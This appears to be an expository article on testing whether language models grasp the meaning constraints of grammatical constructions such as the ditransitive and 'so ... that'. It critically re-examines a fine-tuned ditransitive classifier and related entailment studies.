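# Whether Language Models Grasp the Meaning Constraints of Grammatical Constructions, and How to Test It

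## Constructions, their meaning constraints and the ways to read a model's judgment

Construction grammar is a family of theories that describe a language as a large stock of learned pairings of form and meaning, called constructions. A word is the simplest kind, pairing a string such as "banana" with the fruit it names. The theory's distinctive claim is that sentence patterns work the same way, so an arrangement of open slots with no fixed words can carry its own meaning. *Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models* (Weissweiler et al., 2023) gives examples ranging from single words through idioms with an open slot ("jog someone's memory") to the fully open pattern behind "He baked her a muffin".

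A language model is a program that learns to predict words from a very large body of text and can therefore give any string of words a probability. Current models write fluent English, including constructions, but their fluency doesn't show how they do it. The meaning of a construction limits which words fit into it. A model that respects this limit may be following the meaning, or it may be following a word pattern that usually accompanies the meaning. Both can lead to the same behavior across hundreds of sentences.

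### The ditransitive

The standard example is the ditransitive, as in "She gave him a book", where a subject and verb are followed by two objects, first the recipient and then the thing received. The best-known analysis is in the 1995 book *Constructions* by Adele Goldberg, a linguist at Princeton. She gives the construction's form as Subj V Obj1 Obj2 and its meaning as "X causes Y to receive Z". The verb "give" already has that meaning, so what the construction adds is easier to see in "She baked him a cake", because "bake" alone doesn't imply that anyone receives anything.

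"He baked her a cake" implies that he intended her to have the cake. The verb "bake" involves a baker and something to bake, but it doesn't supply a recipient. Goldberg (2013), in *Argument Structure Constructions versus Lexical Rules or Derivational Verb Templates*, compares "Sam baked Pat a cake" with "Sam baked a cake for Pat". If Pat is training as a baker and Sam bakes the cake on Pat's behalf for a third person, Sam has baked a cake for Pat but has not baked Pat a cake. Both sentences have the same verb and nouns, so the difference can't come from those words. Goldberg argues elsewhere that it comes from the sentence pattern itself.

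The transfer need not succeed. *Leveraging Lora Fine-Tuning and Knowledge Bases for Construction Identification* (Liu and Wu, 2026) summarises how the 1995 book handles this. Successful transfer is the central sense, from which related senses branch off. With verbs of creation such as "bake", the transfer is intended. With "bequeath", it happens at a later date, and in "teach someone French", it is a metaphorical transfer of knowledge. "He baked her a cake" can therefore be true even if she never receives the cake.

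Some linguists instead attribute the extra meaning to the verb, through a rule that gives "bake" a second sense that includes a recipient. Goldberg argued against that proposal in *The inherent semantics of argument structure* (1992), partly because it multiplies verb senses. The disagreement matters less for testing a language model, because on either account the two-object sentence has the recipient meaning and the sentence with "for" can lack it.

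### What the constraint excludes

A semantic constraint is a limit that a construction's meaning sets on the words or situations that fit it. If the ditransitive means that Y comes to have Z, then Y must be able to have things. Wolfe-Quintero's *The Dative Alternation in English* illustrates this with "Mary sent the boarder the package", which is fine, and "Mary sent the border the package", which is bad. Mary can send a package to the boarder or to the border, because "to" requires only a destination.

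The first object must be understood as coming to have the second, but it need not be a person. "Mary gave the house a coat of paint" is good English, since a house can have a coat of paint. A person in that position does not guarantee a good sentence either. "John opened Mary a beer" works because opening a beer for someone usually ends with that person holding it. "John opened Mary a window" does not work because nobody comes to possess the window.

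A model that had learned only to put a person-word after "sent" would get the boarder and the border right but the window and the house wrong. The person-word would be a surface cue, a visible feature of the string that often accompanies the right answer but isn't the reason for it.

Linguists' judgments of these sentences are less clear-cut than their asterisks suggest. In *On the Gradience of the Dative Alternation*, Bresnan and Nikitina argue from corpus data that some widely repeated contrasts of this sort reflect how probable the situation is, and that the grammar does not forbid the odd-sounding sentence. "The border" can also mean the officials who work there, and then sending the border a package sounds much better. A model that only mildly disfavours the sentence may therefore be roughly right.

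### Where a right answer can come from

A model's preference for "sent the boarder" over "sent the border" may come from co-occurrence, since words for people follow "sent the" more often than words for places do in ordinary text. When the task is a question about a sentence, word overlap can similarly explain the model's answer, since a conclusion that repeats most of its premise's words is often true.

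Another possible source is knowledge of what is plausible in the world. People who bake cakes for others usually hand them over. A model that had learned this about cakes, but nothing about the ditransitive, would still infer from "He baked her a cake" that she was going to get it. It would infer the same from "He baked a cake for her", which differs only in the meaning of its construction and leaves open whether she was going to get the cake.

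We can then say that a model grasps a semantic constraint if its judgment changes when the constructional meaning changes and the other sources stay fixed. The basic tool is the minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one controlled respect. Contrast sets extend it (see "How to build a test"). The definition is behavioural, and in practice keeping the other sources fixed is an ideal. Swapping "baked Pat a cake" for "baked a cake for Pat" changes the meaning but also moves a noun and adds a preposition, so no single pair is conclusive.

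### Reading string probability

The most direct way to read a model's judgment is to look at the probabilities it assigns. Researchers usually convert these to surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, so a word with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and each additional bit halves the probability. The surprisal of a sentence is the sum of the surprisals of its words, each calculated given the words before it.

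This example compares the boarder and the border using invented numbers. The words before the first difference are identical, so their probabilities cancel. In the two-object sentence, that leaves "boarder" or "border", followed by "the" and "package".

| Sentence | "boarder" | "border" |
|---|---|---|
| Mary sent the ___ the package | 13 + 3 + 6 = 22 bits | 10 + 7 + 6 = 23 bits |
| Mary sent the package to the ___ | 12 bits | 9 bits |

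In the top row, the sentence with "boarder" has one bit less surprisal, which makes it twice as probable. But "border" is the more common word, and the bottom row, where the constraint does not apply, shows that this gives it a 3-bit advantage. Moving from the prepositional sentence to the ditransitive therefore lowers the probability of "border" relative to "boarder" by 1 + 3 = 4 bits, a factor of 16. If "boarder" were two bits rarer in both rows, the top row would favor "border", with 23 bits against 24 for "boarder", and a naive test would count the model as failing, even though the 4-bit shift between the rows would be unchanged.

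Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, give a theory of why comparisons like this work at all. They picture a writer who has a message m and puts it into words, either as the grammar prescribes (g = 1) or with an error (g = 0). The probability of a string s sums over all the messages and both cases:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m)

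For a grammatical string s, one message m accounts for nearly all of the sum, so log P(s) is close to log P(m). For an ungrammatical string s′ one error away from s, log P(s′) is close to log P(m) + log ε + log A, where ε is the small chance of an error and A is a term that Hu and colleagues treat as constant across pairs. Subtracting one from the other cancels log P(m) and leaves the drop in log probability due to the error, which is what a grammar test is meant to measure.

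Without the subtraction, an improbable message can raise a sentence's surprisal more than a grammatical error does. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, gives the grammatical "The moons emerge" a higher surprisal than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. Evelina Leivada and colleagues object that people can judge a sentence on its own, so a model with real grammatical knowledge should have a probability threshold with good sentences above it and bad ones below. On the theory of Hu and colleagues, even a model with excellent grammar should have no such threshold, because good sentences can carry very improbable messages.

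Hu and colleagues tested this on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. The log-probabilities of the good and bad sentences in a pair were correlated, and the correlation was generally weaker when the two sentences differed more in meaning. The difference in log-probability also correlated with the difference in human acceptability ratings. When they pooled the English sentences and tried to separate good from bad with a single threshold, the separation score never exceeded 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, even after corrections for length and word frequency. The same models, GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B (2024), chose the right member of a pair about 80% of the time. That figure is dated, but the argument against thresholds does not depend on it.

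Semantic constraints are a harder case than the theory was built for. The boarder and the border are different things, so the two sentences carry different messages and log P(m) does not cancel. The bottom row of the table is meant to remove most of the difference in log P(m), but it cannot remove all of it. If words for people are simply more likely after "sent the", that also contributes to the 4 bits.

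### Asking the model directly

One can also ask the model directly whether "Mary sent the border the package" is a good sentence. The answer then depends on the model's grasp of the sentence and also on whether it can interpret the question and turn what it has learned into a reply. Hu and colleagues give the example of a model that has never seen the word "grammatical". It could have learned the structure of English perfectly and still be unable to answer when asked whether a sentence is grammatical.

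*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) measures how much models' answers to prompts differ from the probabilities they assign. Hu and Levy gave six models (three versions of Flan-T5 and three GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models) the same items in two ways. In the direct version, they compared probabilities, such as those of "arrow" and "interview" after "The archer released the". In the prompted version, they asked which word was more likely to come next, using three different wordings. The items covered next-word prediction, plausibility (395 pairs like the archer example) and English syntax (735 items).

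Reading a model's probabilities directly was nearly always at least as accurate as prompting it. One exception was a small follow-up in Chinese, where GPT-3.5 scored 0.6 by probability and 0.8 by prompt on pair comparison. The two methods agreed less as the question moved further from next-word prediction. Asking about both sentences in a pair at once gave better answers than asking about each alone, at least for models that were already above chance.

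Hu and Levy conclude that a failed prompt is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks a generalisation. The models they tested are long out of date, and the gap between prompted answers and probability measurements may well be different in current ones, but the reasoning still applies.

A model's correct answer to a prompt may come from memorization, because textbooks and papers print famous example sentences with asterisks marking the unacceptable ones. Even so, prompting is often the only way to get a model's judgment, because many companies do not expose their models' probabilities. OpenAI withdrew access to probabilities for one of its GPT-3.5 models two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper.

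### Inference tasks and probes

An inference task asks what follows from a sentence instead of asking for a judgment of the sentence itself. The usual format is natural language inference (NLI), where the task is to determine whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it or leaves it open. "Pat baked Chris a cake" entails that Pat intended Chris to have the cake, while "Pat baked a cake for Chris" leaves that open. A model that answers "entails" both times is probably relying on what usually happens to cakes. Of the four readings, this one comes closest to the meaning, because the model has to use the meaning to answer. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, since the model may have understood the construction and made a mistake in a later step.

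To probe a model, researchers train a small classifier to detect some distinction from the internal vectors the model computes for a sentence, without looking at the model's output. If the classifier succeeds, the vectors contain information about the distinction, but the model may make little or no use of it.

Weissweiler and colleagues describe their earlier work on the comparative correlative ("The bigger, the better"), in which a probe easily distinguished real instances from lookalikes. But when the models had to apply the construction's meaning to a situation, none did better than chance. Those models date from 2022 or earlier, so the result doesn't show how newer ones perform.

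Grammatical sentences tend to be more probable, so a probe that seems to detect grammaticality may also be detecting probability instead. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) describes a control for this. The experimenters reverse the usual link by training the probe on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, then test it on new sentences. A probe that tracks only probability should fall to chance accuracy, while one that tracks grammaticality should lose little accuracy. The same control would work for a semantic constraint, with plausibility in place of probability.

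### Whether text alone can teach the meaning

Researchers disagree about whether language models could have any grasp of meaning for these tests to find. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning, even in principle. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate, and they argue that those intentions are not in the text. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two English speakers and learns to imitate their messages very well, but it cannot help when one of them needs practical advice about an attacking bear.

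The usage-based view is that people learn form and meaning together, from the uses they encounter. Goldberg (2024), in *Usage-based constructionist approaches and Large Language Models*, notes that "give" accounts for roughly half of all ditransitives in English. On this view, the pattern takes on the meaning of its most common verb, which is why "She baked him something" implies a transfer. Plain text contains this kind of skew, so a model could learn it. Goldberg had privately doubted that training on text alone would ever produce convincing language, but reports that ChatGPT changed her mind. She also grants that no human could learn a language by listening to the radio, since people rely on shared situations and on guessing what others intend.

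Weissweiler and colleagues worry that even if constructions are important, word prediction may not teach a model what they mean. To fill in a missing word, a model certainly needs the construction's structure but may rarely need its meaning, so training may do little to teach that meaning.

Both sides of the argument have used versions of the sentence "She sneezed the foam off her cappuccino", in which the pattern supplies a motion that "sneeze" lacks. In a 2023 paper, Weissweiler and colleagues used DeepL to translate it into German, Italian and Turkish, and the translations lost the part where the foam leaves the cup. In March 2023, Goldberg asked GPT-4 what a nearly identical sentence means and got a correct, detailed explanation. These are single trials on old systems. They also test the systems in different ways, one by translation and the other by a direct question, so the disagreement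 between them is hard to interpret.

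## The ditransitive construction and a fine-tuned classifier

Linguists have described the meaning of the ditransitive in great detail, so it is a good test of whether training can teach a model what a construction means. In January 2026, Liu and Wu of Sichuan International Studies University reported training a small language model to decide whether an English sentence is a ditransitive. The small model outperformed a much larger one without this training. Liu and Wu examined both models' mistakes and concluded that training had moved the small model from "guessing based on surface correlations" to judging by meaning.

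The classifier works and may well be useful to linguists, but the conclusion about meaning is much less well supported. Almost every misclassified sentence that Liu and Wu print contains a two-object phrase with its ordinary meaning of transfer. The model's "yes" counts as wrong only because their labelling rules exclude that kind of sentence.

### The task and the labels

The sentences come from the British National Corpus, a large collection of British writing and transcribed speech. Liu and Wu searched it with the pattern `_VV* (_PN*|_NP0) * _NN*`, which matches a verb followed by a pronoun or name, some optional material and a noun, as in "gave him a book". The search returned more than 120,000 hits. They drew 5,500 at random, used 5,000 for training and held out the other 500.

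The pattern is imprecise. It matches "Thank you, sir", because the comma fills the optional slot, and it misses recipients of more than one word, such as "her friend". Liu and Wu describe the lone asterisk as matching any number of words, but according to CWB's *The Common Elementary Query Language (CEQL)*, which specifies the query syntax of the corpus's main web interface, it matches one optional word. If they ran the search in that interface, the pattern matches "gave him a book" but not "gave him a good book".

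That matters for their claim that the tuned model can recognize the construction despite long modifiers. They illustrate the difficulty with a professor who gave "the hardworking student a valuable research opportunity". The pattern can't retrieve that phrase, because the recipient starts with "the". The test sentences could be long and tangled, but the two-object phrases in them were probably short.

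Two linguistics graduate students labelled the sentences after ten hours of training. They counted a sentence as a ditransitive if it had the right form and its meaning involved a transfer. On a pilot batch of 100 sentences, their Cohen's kappa was 0.85, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If the batch had the usual share of ditransitives, they disagreed on about five sentences.

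The prompt, which was the same for every system, also required a double-object verb with a transfer meaning. The sentence could be an imperative but not "a question, clause, fragment, or idiom". These exclusions explain most of the published mistakes.

### The three systems

The model that Liu and Wu trained was Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba with eight billion parameters. They used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all the weights in a model. LoRA leaves each large weight matrix W as it was and adds a correction to it:

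W + s · BA

Here B and A are narrow matrices, s is a fixed scaling constant, and training changes only B and A. Liu and Wu used matrices of width 8, so they trained about 0.1% of the model's parameters. The whole job cost 18 yuan, less than three US dollars.

They compared it with Qwen3-Max, a much larger Alibaba model, which they used without fine-tuning through its public chat site. They pasted in the test sentences ten at a time and concede that the size of the batch may have affected the answers.

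The remaining system was Qwen2.5-72B, an older model from 2024, combined with retrieval-augmented generation. For each query, software searched a collection of texts by keyword and added the matching passages to the prompt. The collection held Goldberg's 1995 book, her *Constructions at Work* from 2006, and more than a hundred papers on construction grammar. The aim was to test whether theory alone could replace labelled examples.

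### Rebuilding the counts

The tuned model reached an accuracy of 0.936, Qwen3-Max 0.898 and the system with theory texts 0.792. Liu and Wu also give precision, the share of a system's "yes" answers that were right, and recall, the share of real ditransitives it found. They don't print the underlying counts, so the ones that follow are reconstructed from the rounded scores, which determine them.

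The reported scores imply that 114 of the 500 test sentences were ditransitives. The tuned model's accuracy was 0.936, so it made 32 errors. Its recall was 0.974, so it missed 2.6% of the ditransitives. Its precision was 0.793, so it gave about 26 wrong "yes" answers for every 100 right ones. If the test set holds P ditransitives, the model missed 0.026P of them and gave about 0.254P wrong "yes" answers. These errors total 0.28P, which equals 32 only if P is 114. The same value of P reproduces every score for the other two systems.

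| System | Accuracy | Ditransitives missed (of 114) | False positives (of 386) | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned Qwen3-8B | 0.936 | 3 | 29 | 32 |
| Untuned Qwen3-Max | 0.898 | 12 | 39 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-72B with theory texts | 0.792 | 60 | 44 | 104 |
| Answering "no" every time | 0.772 | 114 | 0 | 114 |

A program that ignored the sentence would score 0.772 (bottom row), and the system with theory texts got only ten more sentences right than that. The tuned model got 19 more sentences right than Qwen3-Max, with nine fewer misses and ten fewer false positives.

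One can also work out how far the two models' errors overlap. Liu and Wu compared the systems in pairs with McNemar's test, which ignores the sentences where both systems are right or both are wrong. If b is the number of sentences that only Qwen3-Max got wrong and c the number that only the tuned model got wrong, the usual form of the test statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

The difference b − c must be 51 − 32 = 19, and the reported value is 6.11. That fits b = 36 and c = 17, since 18² / 53 is 6.11. The paper's other two comparisons also fit the rebuilt counts. So the tuned model was right on 36 sentences that Qwen3-Max got wrong and wrong on 17 that Qwen3-Max got right, and both models were wrong on another 15.

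Those 17 are more than half of the tuned model's errors. It missed only three ditransitives, so at least 14 of the 17 must be false positives, sentences that Qwen3-Max had correctly rejected. Liu and Wu interpret the errors as a shift from "form-driven to semantics-driven" judgment, but the counts seem to fit better with two models that have somewhat different boundaries for what counts as a ditransitive.

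### The published mistakes, one by one

Liu and Wu print three mistakes by each model. All six are false positives, in which the model answered "yes" and the label was "no".

One of Qwen3-Max's errors is on a sentence that begins "If Odin does not bring them peace and good harvests". Liu and Wu grant that "bring them peace and good harvests" has the right form, but the label is "no" because the phrase is in an if-clause. The phrase still has the construction's meaning, since Odin would bring something and "they" would have it. The if-clause makes the transfer hypothetical but doesn't change the construction. Qwen3-Max failed to apply the rule about clauses.

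Another is "I'll give her a call and find out". Liu and Wu say that "give her a call" is an idiom that means the transfer of an action, not a possession. Of the examples, this one comes closest to being about meaning, because nobody ends up owning a call. But Goldberg's analysis, which they adopt, also covers metaphorical transfers such as "teach someone French", so "her" counts as a recipient. A labeller can still decide to exclude idioms, but a model that accepts the sentence hasn't misread it.

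In the third, West African leaders demand a ceasefire, "giving ECOMOG carte blanche" to enforce it. ECOMOG, a regional military force, receives a free hand. The annotation rules allow organisations as recipients, so nothing is wrong with the meaning. The label is "no" because "giving" is a participle that depends on the main clause.

Liu and Wu take these three cases as evidence that Qwen3-Max matches a sequence of subject, verb, noun and noun. They may be right, but a reader who judged only by whether the two-object phrase expresses a transfer would give the same three answers. The exclusions for questions, clauses and participles concern the form of the sentence, so a model that learns to apply them more accurately has improved at judging form.

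The instruction was also easy to misread. Taken literally, a ban on any "clause" would exclude every complete sentence, since "She gave him a book" is a clause. The students presumably meant subordinate clauses, and had ten hours of training to sort that out. The tuned model had 5,000 labelled examples to learn from, while Qwen3-Max had only the word "clause".

The tuned model's mistakes are mostly of the same kind. In "provided one gives him no work to do", the two-object phrase sits in a conditional clause, as it does in the sentence about Odin. Both models gave the same answer to this kind of sentence, but Liu and Wu describe Qwen3-Max's error as a failure to recognise the structure and the tuned model's as a subtler misjudgement of its status.

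Another false positive is a sentence whose speaker had "some petty cash with which to buy them all sandwiches". Liu and Wu's explanation is that the model took "had some petty cash" for the ditransitive and attached "them" to it as the recipient. A simpler explanation is that the model relied on "buy them all sandwiches", which is itself a two-object phrase with "them" as the recipient and also fits the search pattern. The model answered only "yes" or "no" for the whole sentence, so we can't tell from its output which words it relied on.

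The model may really be wrong about the remaining sentence, "I earned a few sous so I became more fantastical", because "earned a few sous" has no recipient. Liu and Wu suggest that the verb caused the error, since "earn" can take two objects, as in "it earned him a medal". If so, the tuned model used a surface cue, which would count against their conclusion. But the search pattern requires a pronoun or name straight after the verb, and "earned a few sous" doesn't have one. The phrase that matched the pattern must be in the part they replaced with an ellipsis, and the model may have been responding to that phrase.

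So five of the six examples are about the labelling rules, and the sixth is unclear. Liu and Wu make the same point in passing about the tuned model, noting that its wrong answers are mostly double-object constructions in questions and subordinate clauses.

Other linguists would have labelled several of these sentences the other way. In *Annotation Scheme for English Argument Structure Constructions Treebank*, Sung and Kyle (2024) had annotators mark constructions in 10,204 sentences by native speakers and learners. They count constructions in non-finite clauses, and they treat a question as the same construction because, citing Goldberg, they hold that such constructions don't dictate word order. Under that scheme "giving ECOMOG carte blanche" and "buy them all sandwiches" are ditransitives, so "yes" is correct. Errors that depend on which team's guidelines are used are poor evidence about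 a model's grasp of meaning.

### Error analysis as evidence

Reading through a model's mistakes is still worth doing, because an accuracy score alone gives no hint of why the model errs. But it yields only a hypothesis. *iSEA* (2022) describes a tool with which users form such a hypothesis and then test it on a chosen subset of the data. Liu and Wu formed a hypothesis and reported it as a finding without testing it.

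The sample of mistakes was also lopsided, because Liu and Wu give no examples of missed cases. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) recommends that developers look at both missed cases and false positives, and check whether the errors depend on how they worded the prompt. Misses fell from 12 to 3, a larger proportional drop than in false positives, and missed ditransitives are where one would look for a failure to understand meaning. For example, a model that didn't understand that "bake" can involve a recipient would miss "She baked him a cake".

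It would have been easy to check the prompt by rewriting the instruction to say that the two-object phrase must be in the main clause and must not depend on a participle, then running Qwen3-Max on the same 500 sentences again. If most of its 39 false positives disappeared, the tuned model's advantage would come largely from training on labels that show where the annotators drew the line. One could also delete the "if", leaving "Odin does not bring them peace and good harvests". The label should change to "yes", although the two-object phrase and the relation between Odin and the recipients stay the same.

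Expectations can also influence this sort of reading, as *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it* (2021) warns. Liu and Wu began from the view that untuned models have the form of a construction without its meaning, and they found that pattern in the mistakes. That view rests on their summary of earlier research, which isn't reliable. They cite Zhou, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Constructions Are So Difficult That Even Large Language Models Get Them Right*, for the finding that models confuse "I called him a cab" with "I called him a liar", but those experiments are about sentences with "so ... that", which the next section covers. They also credit a 2018 study with results on GPT-3, which came out in 2020.

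### Whether tuning changed the model

Showing that training changed how a model judges sentences requires testing it before and after. Liu and Wu ran Qwen3-8B on the test sentences only after tuning it, so nobody knows what the 5,000 examples changed. Qwen3-Max is larger and was trained differently, so its mistakes don't show how Qwen3-8B judged sentences before tuning. The untuned Qwen3-8B could have been much worse than Qwen3-Max, in which case the tuning achieved more than the comparison with Qwen3-Max suggests. It might also have made the same mistakes about if-clauses that the tuned version makes.

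The comparison they did run is fragile. The p-value for the tuned model against Qwen3-Max is 0.0134, and the threshold after correcting for three comparisons is 0.0167. With the rebuilt counts, one more mistake by the tuned model would have raised the p-value above that threshold, to about 0.018 or 0.021, depending on whether Qwen3-Max also got that sentence wrong.

Liu and Wu may have chosen their model using the same sentences they tested it on. They tried out combinations of the learning rate and other settings, and stopped training at the fourth pass through the data, when "validation accuracy peaked". They call the 500 held-out sentences the "validation set" when they describe the data and the "test set" when they give the results. If these are the same sentences, as the arithmetic of 5,000 plus 500 suggests, then they picked the version of the model that did best on the sentences they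 scored it on. This usually raises the score only slightly, but here even one more correct sentence is enough to matter.

Even a solid p-value would show only that the error rates differ. Liu and Wu write that the test proves the model has moved past form to the "semantic essence" of possession transfer, but McNemar's test uses only two numbers, 36 and 17, and can't show the reason for either.

### Cues that could do the same job

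The test set has no controlled items that have the ditransitive form but violate its meaning constraints. Its sentences come from a corpus, and hardly anyone writes "Mary sent the border the package". The annotation rules do reject inanimate recipients, but Liu and Wu illustrate that rule with an invented sentence about awarding "it" a medal. Most of the "no" sentences must be of other kinds. The pattern would also pick up phrases like "saw him last week" and "called him a liar", which a model can distinguish from "gave him a book" by vocabulary alone, without relying on the difference in meaning.

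A classifier could probably label many sentences correctly from the verb alone. *Meaning-infused grammar* (2025) puts "give" at roughly 40% of all uses of the two-object pattern, so a program that answered "yes" to "give", "tell", "send" and a handful of other verbs might do respectably. Liu and Wu didn't try one. Their prompt even encourages reliance on the verb, since it requires a double-object verb with a transfer meaning. That requirement is hard to reconcile with Goldberg's account of "bake", and a model that followed the prompt literally would reject "She baked him a cake".

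The excluded sentence types also contain visible cues: "if" or "provided" near the phrase, a verb ending in "-ing", or a question mark. A classifier trained on labels that depend on these cues can learn the cues rather than the meaning (see "Fine-tuning on inference examples"). A contrast set tests for this with sentences that keep the cues but change the meaning (see "How to build a test").

The same difficulty affects a companion study, Liu and Wu's *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (February 2026). It uses 800 sentences from British and American fiction, 200 for each of four constructions: the ditransitive, the resultative ("She painted the wall red"), caused motion ("He pushed the cart into the garage") and the "way" construction ("He fought his way to the top"). Liu and Wu fed the sentences to BERT, a Google model from 2018, and trained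 probes on its internal vectors. The chance level was 25%.

After the second of BERT's twelve layers, the probes could distinguish the four constructions, and the "way" sentences formed the tightest and most isolated group. Liu and Wu take this as evidence that BERT encodes constructions as abstract pairings of form and meaning. But a representation of form would be enough to separate the constructions. Every "way" sentence contains the word "way", and the other three constructions differ in their word classes, such as whether an adjective or a preposition follows the object. Liu and Wu retrieved the sentences with search patterns built on those differences.

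### Theory texts and worked examples

The system with theory texts missed 60 of the 114 ditransitives, and Liu and Wu conclude that theory needs examples to go with it. They may be right, but this system also used a different underlying model from the others. Liu and Wu didn't run that model, Qwen2.5-72B, without the texts, so the texts could have helped, hurt or made no difference. They also chose a lightweight keyword search that they acknowledge is less accurate, and it may often have found irrelevant passages.

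An older experiment includes the missing control. In *Leveraging pre-trained language models for linguistic analysis*, Sung and Kyle (2024) asked GPT-4 to label constructions in 282 sentences, 46 of which were marked as ditransitives in their own annotated collection. They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. GPT-4 scored 0.612 on ditransitives with no examples or explanation, 0.512 when the prompt described each construction's meaning, and 0.436 when it described each construction's syntax. With three worked examples, it scored 0.673.

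Descriptions didn't always hurt performance. On caused-motion sentences, GPT-4's score rose from 0.121 to 0.225 with the description of meaning, though that is still low. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a current model might make much better use of a definition.

Sung and Kyle also fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 relative of BERT that is tiny by today's standards, on their annotated sentences. It scored 0.945 on the same ditransitives. In a separate run, it scored 0.867 with only 469 training sentences and 0.920 with twice as many. So under a labelling scheme very different from Liu and Wu's, a small model trained on examples again beat a much larger one given only instructions. Labelled examples convey where a particular group of annotators draws the line, which a paragraph of theory does badly, so RoBERTa could have scored higher without grasping the meaning of giving better than GPT-4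 did.

### What the tuned model is good for

Despite those limits, Liu and Wu show that a small open model, tuned for the price of a coffee, can apply one team's definition of the ditransitive to corpus sentences with very few errors, which is useful in practice. Its error rate of 6.4% isn't far above the rate at which the two annotators probably disagreed in the pilot, so some of the 32 errors may be disputable labels.

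For a linguist who wants to collect ditransitives, recall matters most, because people can throw out false positives by hand but can't recover sentences they never see. In the test set, a person could find 111 of the 114 ditransitives by reading the 140 flagged sentences instead of all 500. If 19% of the 120,000 hits in the whole search are real ditransitives, as in the full sample, the model would flag about 30,000 hits, and roughly three-quarters of those would be right.

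These figures hold only for sentences like those in the training data. Liu and Wu tested only sentences from the British National Corpus, and included recipients longer than one word only by accident. The classifier would also apply the labelling rules it was trained on. Those rules discard ditransitives in if-clauses, so a linguist studying how people use them would need a new set of labels.

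## Three constructions that share the form "so ... that"

"It was so big that it fell over", "I was so happy that I was freed" and "I was so certain that I saw you" all have "so", an adjective, "that" and a clause, in that order, but they differ in what causes what. In the first, the thing fell over because it was big. In the second, the speaker was happy because they were freed, so the clause gives the cause. In the third, neither part causes the other.

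Liu and Wu's classifier could have labeled many sentences correctly by looking at the verb. Zhou and colleagues chose sentences with "so ... that" for their test because these offer far fewer such cues. Like other linguists, they call the pattern with "big" the causal excess construction, since too much of something causes a result. "Happy" heads an affective adjective phrase (about feelings), and "certain" heads an epistemic one (about belief).

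### Deleting "so"

Some adjectives, such as "happy" and "certain" but not "big", can take a "that" clause on their own, much as some verbs can take an object. In the causal excess construction, the "that" clause depends on "so" and has nothing to attach to without it.

"Happy" complicates matters because it also fits the causal excess construction, as in "I was so happy that I cried". Deleting "so" from that example leaves a grammatical sentence with a different meaning.

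| Sentence | What caused what | After deleting "so" |
|---|---|---|
| It was so big that it fell over | the size caused the fall | ungrammatical |
| I was so happy that I cried | the happiness caused the crying | grammatical, but the speaker is now glad about the crying |
| I was so happy that I was freed | being freed caused the happiness | grammatical, with the same causation |
| I was so certain that I saw you | nothing | grammatical, still no causation |

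A sentence can even hold both kinds of clause at once: "I was so happy that I was freed that I cried."

Zhou and colleagues collected 323 such sentences with 212 different adjectives from Wikipedia and Amazon reviews. In 111 pairs, the same adjective appears once in the causal excess construction and once in an affective or epistemic phrase. For example, one sentence describes a king so proud that he "wanted to rule heaven", which is a result of his pride, and its pair describes a father proud of something his son had done. The other 101 sentences have adjectives like "big", which allow only causal excess. Within the pairs, the adjective alone can't distinguish the constructions. The reported percentages are consistent with 83 affective sentences and only 28 epistemic ones, so the epistemic figures are uncertain.

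### The entailment test

For the main test, Zhou and colleagues gave a model one of the paired sentences, followed by the same sentence without "so", and asked whether the second follows from the first. "I was so happy that I was freed" entails its shortened version, because removing "so" only makes the happiness less extreme. "I was so happy that I cried" does not entail "I was happy that I cried", because people can cry from happiness without being glad that they cried.

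They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, an open model from Meta. All three are several generations old, so the results may not apply to current models. The models got fewer than 10% of the causal excess items right and about 90% of the affective and epistemic ones.

The 90% accuracy doesn't by itself show that the models can tell the constructions apart, because "entailment" is the right answer for every affective and epistemic item and the models gave that answer to nearly everything. If a model answers "entailment" at the same rate p whatever the construction, it will be right on a share p of the items where that is the answer and on at most 1 − p of the others, so its two accuracies add up to at most 100%. The sum here is about 100%, whereas a model that can tell the constructions apart and uses the difference must score above 100%, and a perfect model would score 200%.

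The items themselves are open to some doubt. Zhou and colleagues report no human answers, and a charitable reader might take "I was happy that I cried" as a careless version of the original with a word missing, which would make "entailment" a sensible reply. A model that gives this answer for that reason has still missed what "so" contributes, but the mistake is milder than an accuracy below 10% suggests.

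### Word overlap

The result repeats a well-known failure from five years earlier. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) described the lexical overlap heuristic, a shortcut that answers "entailment" whenever all the words of the second sentence are in the first. The heuristic correctly predicts that "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but it wrongly predicts the same for "The actor was paid by the judge", because the words are the same.

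A model can easily learn the overlap shortcut from its training examples. In MNLI, a standard collection of nearly 393,000 inference examples, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 that support the shortcut and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the first sentence contains a negation and the second doesn't, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right by answering "contradiction" whenever a negation disappears, and keep using the overlap shortcut for everything else.

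They then built a test set called HANS, in which the shortcut and its close relatives give the right answer on half of the items and the wrong answer on the rest. Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, were almost perfect on the half where the shortcut works. On the other half they mostly scored below 10%, where guessing would give 50%. BERT got none of the items right that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". People recruited online also found HANS hard, but they did about equally well on the two halves (75% and 77%), so the shortcut doesn't explain their mistakes.

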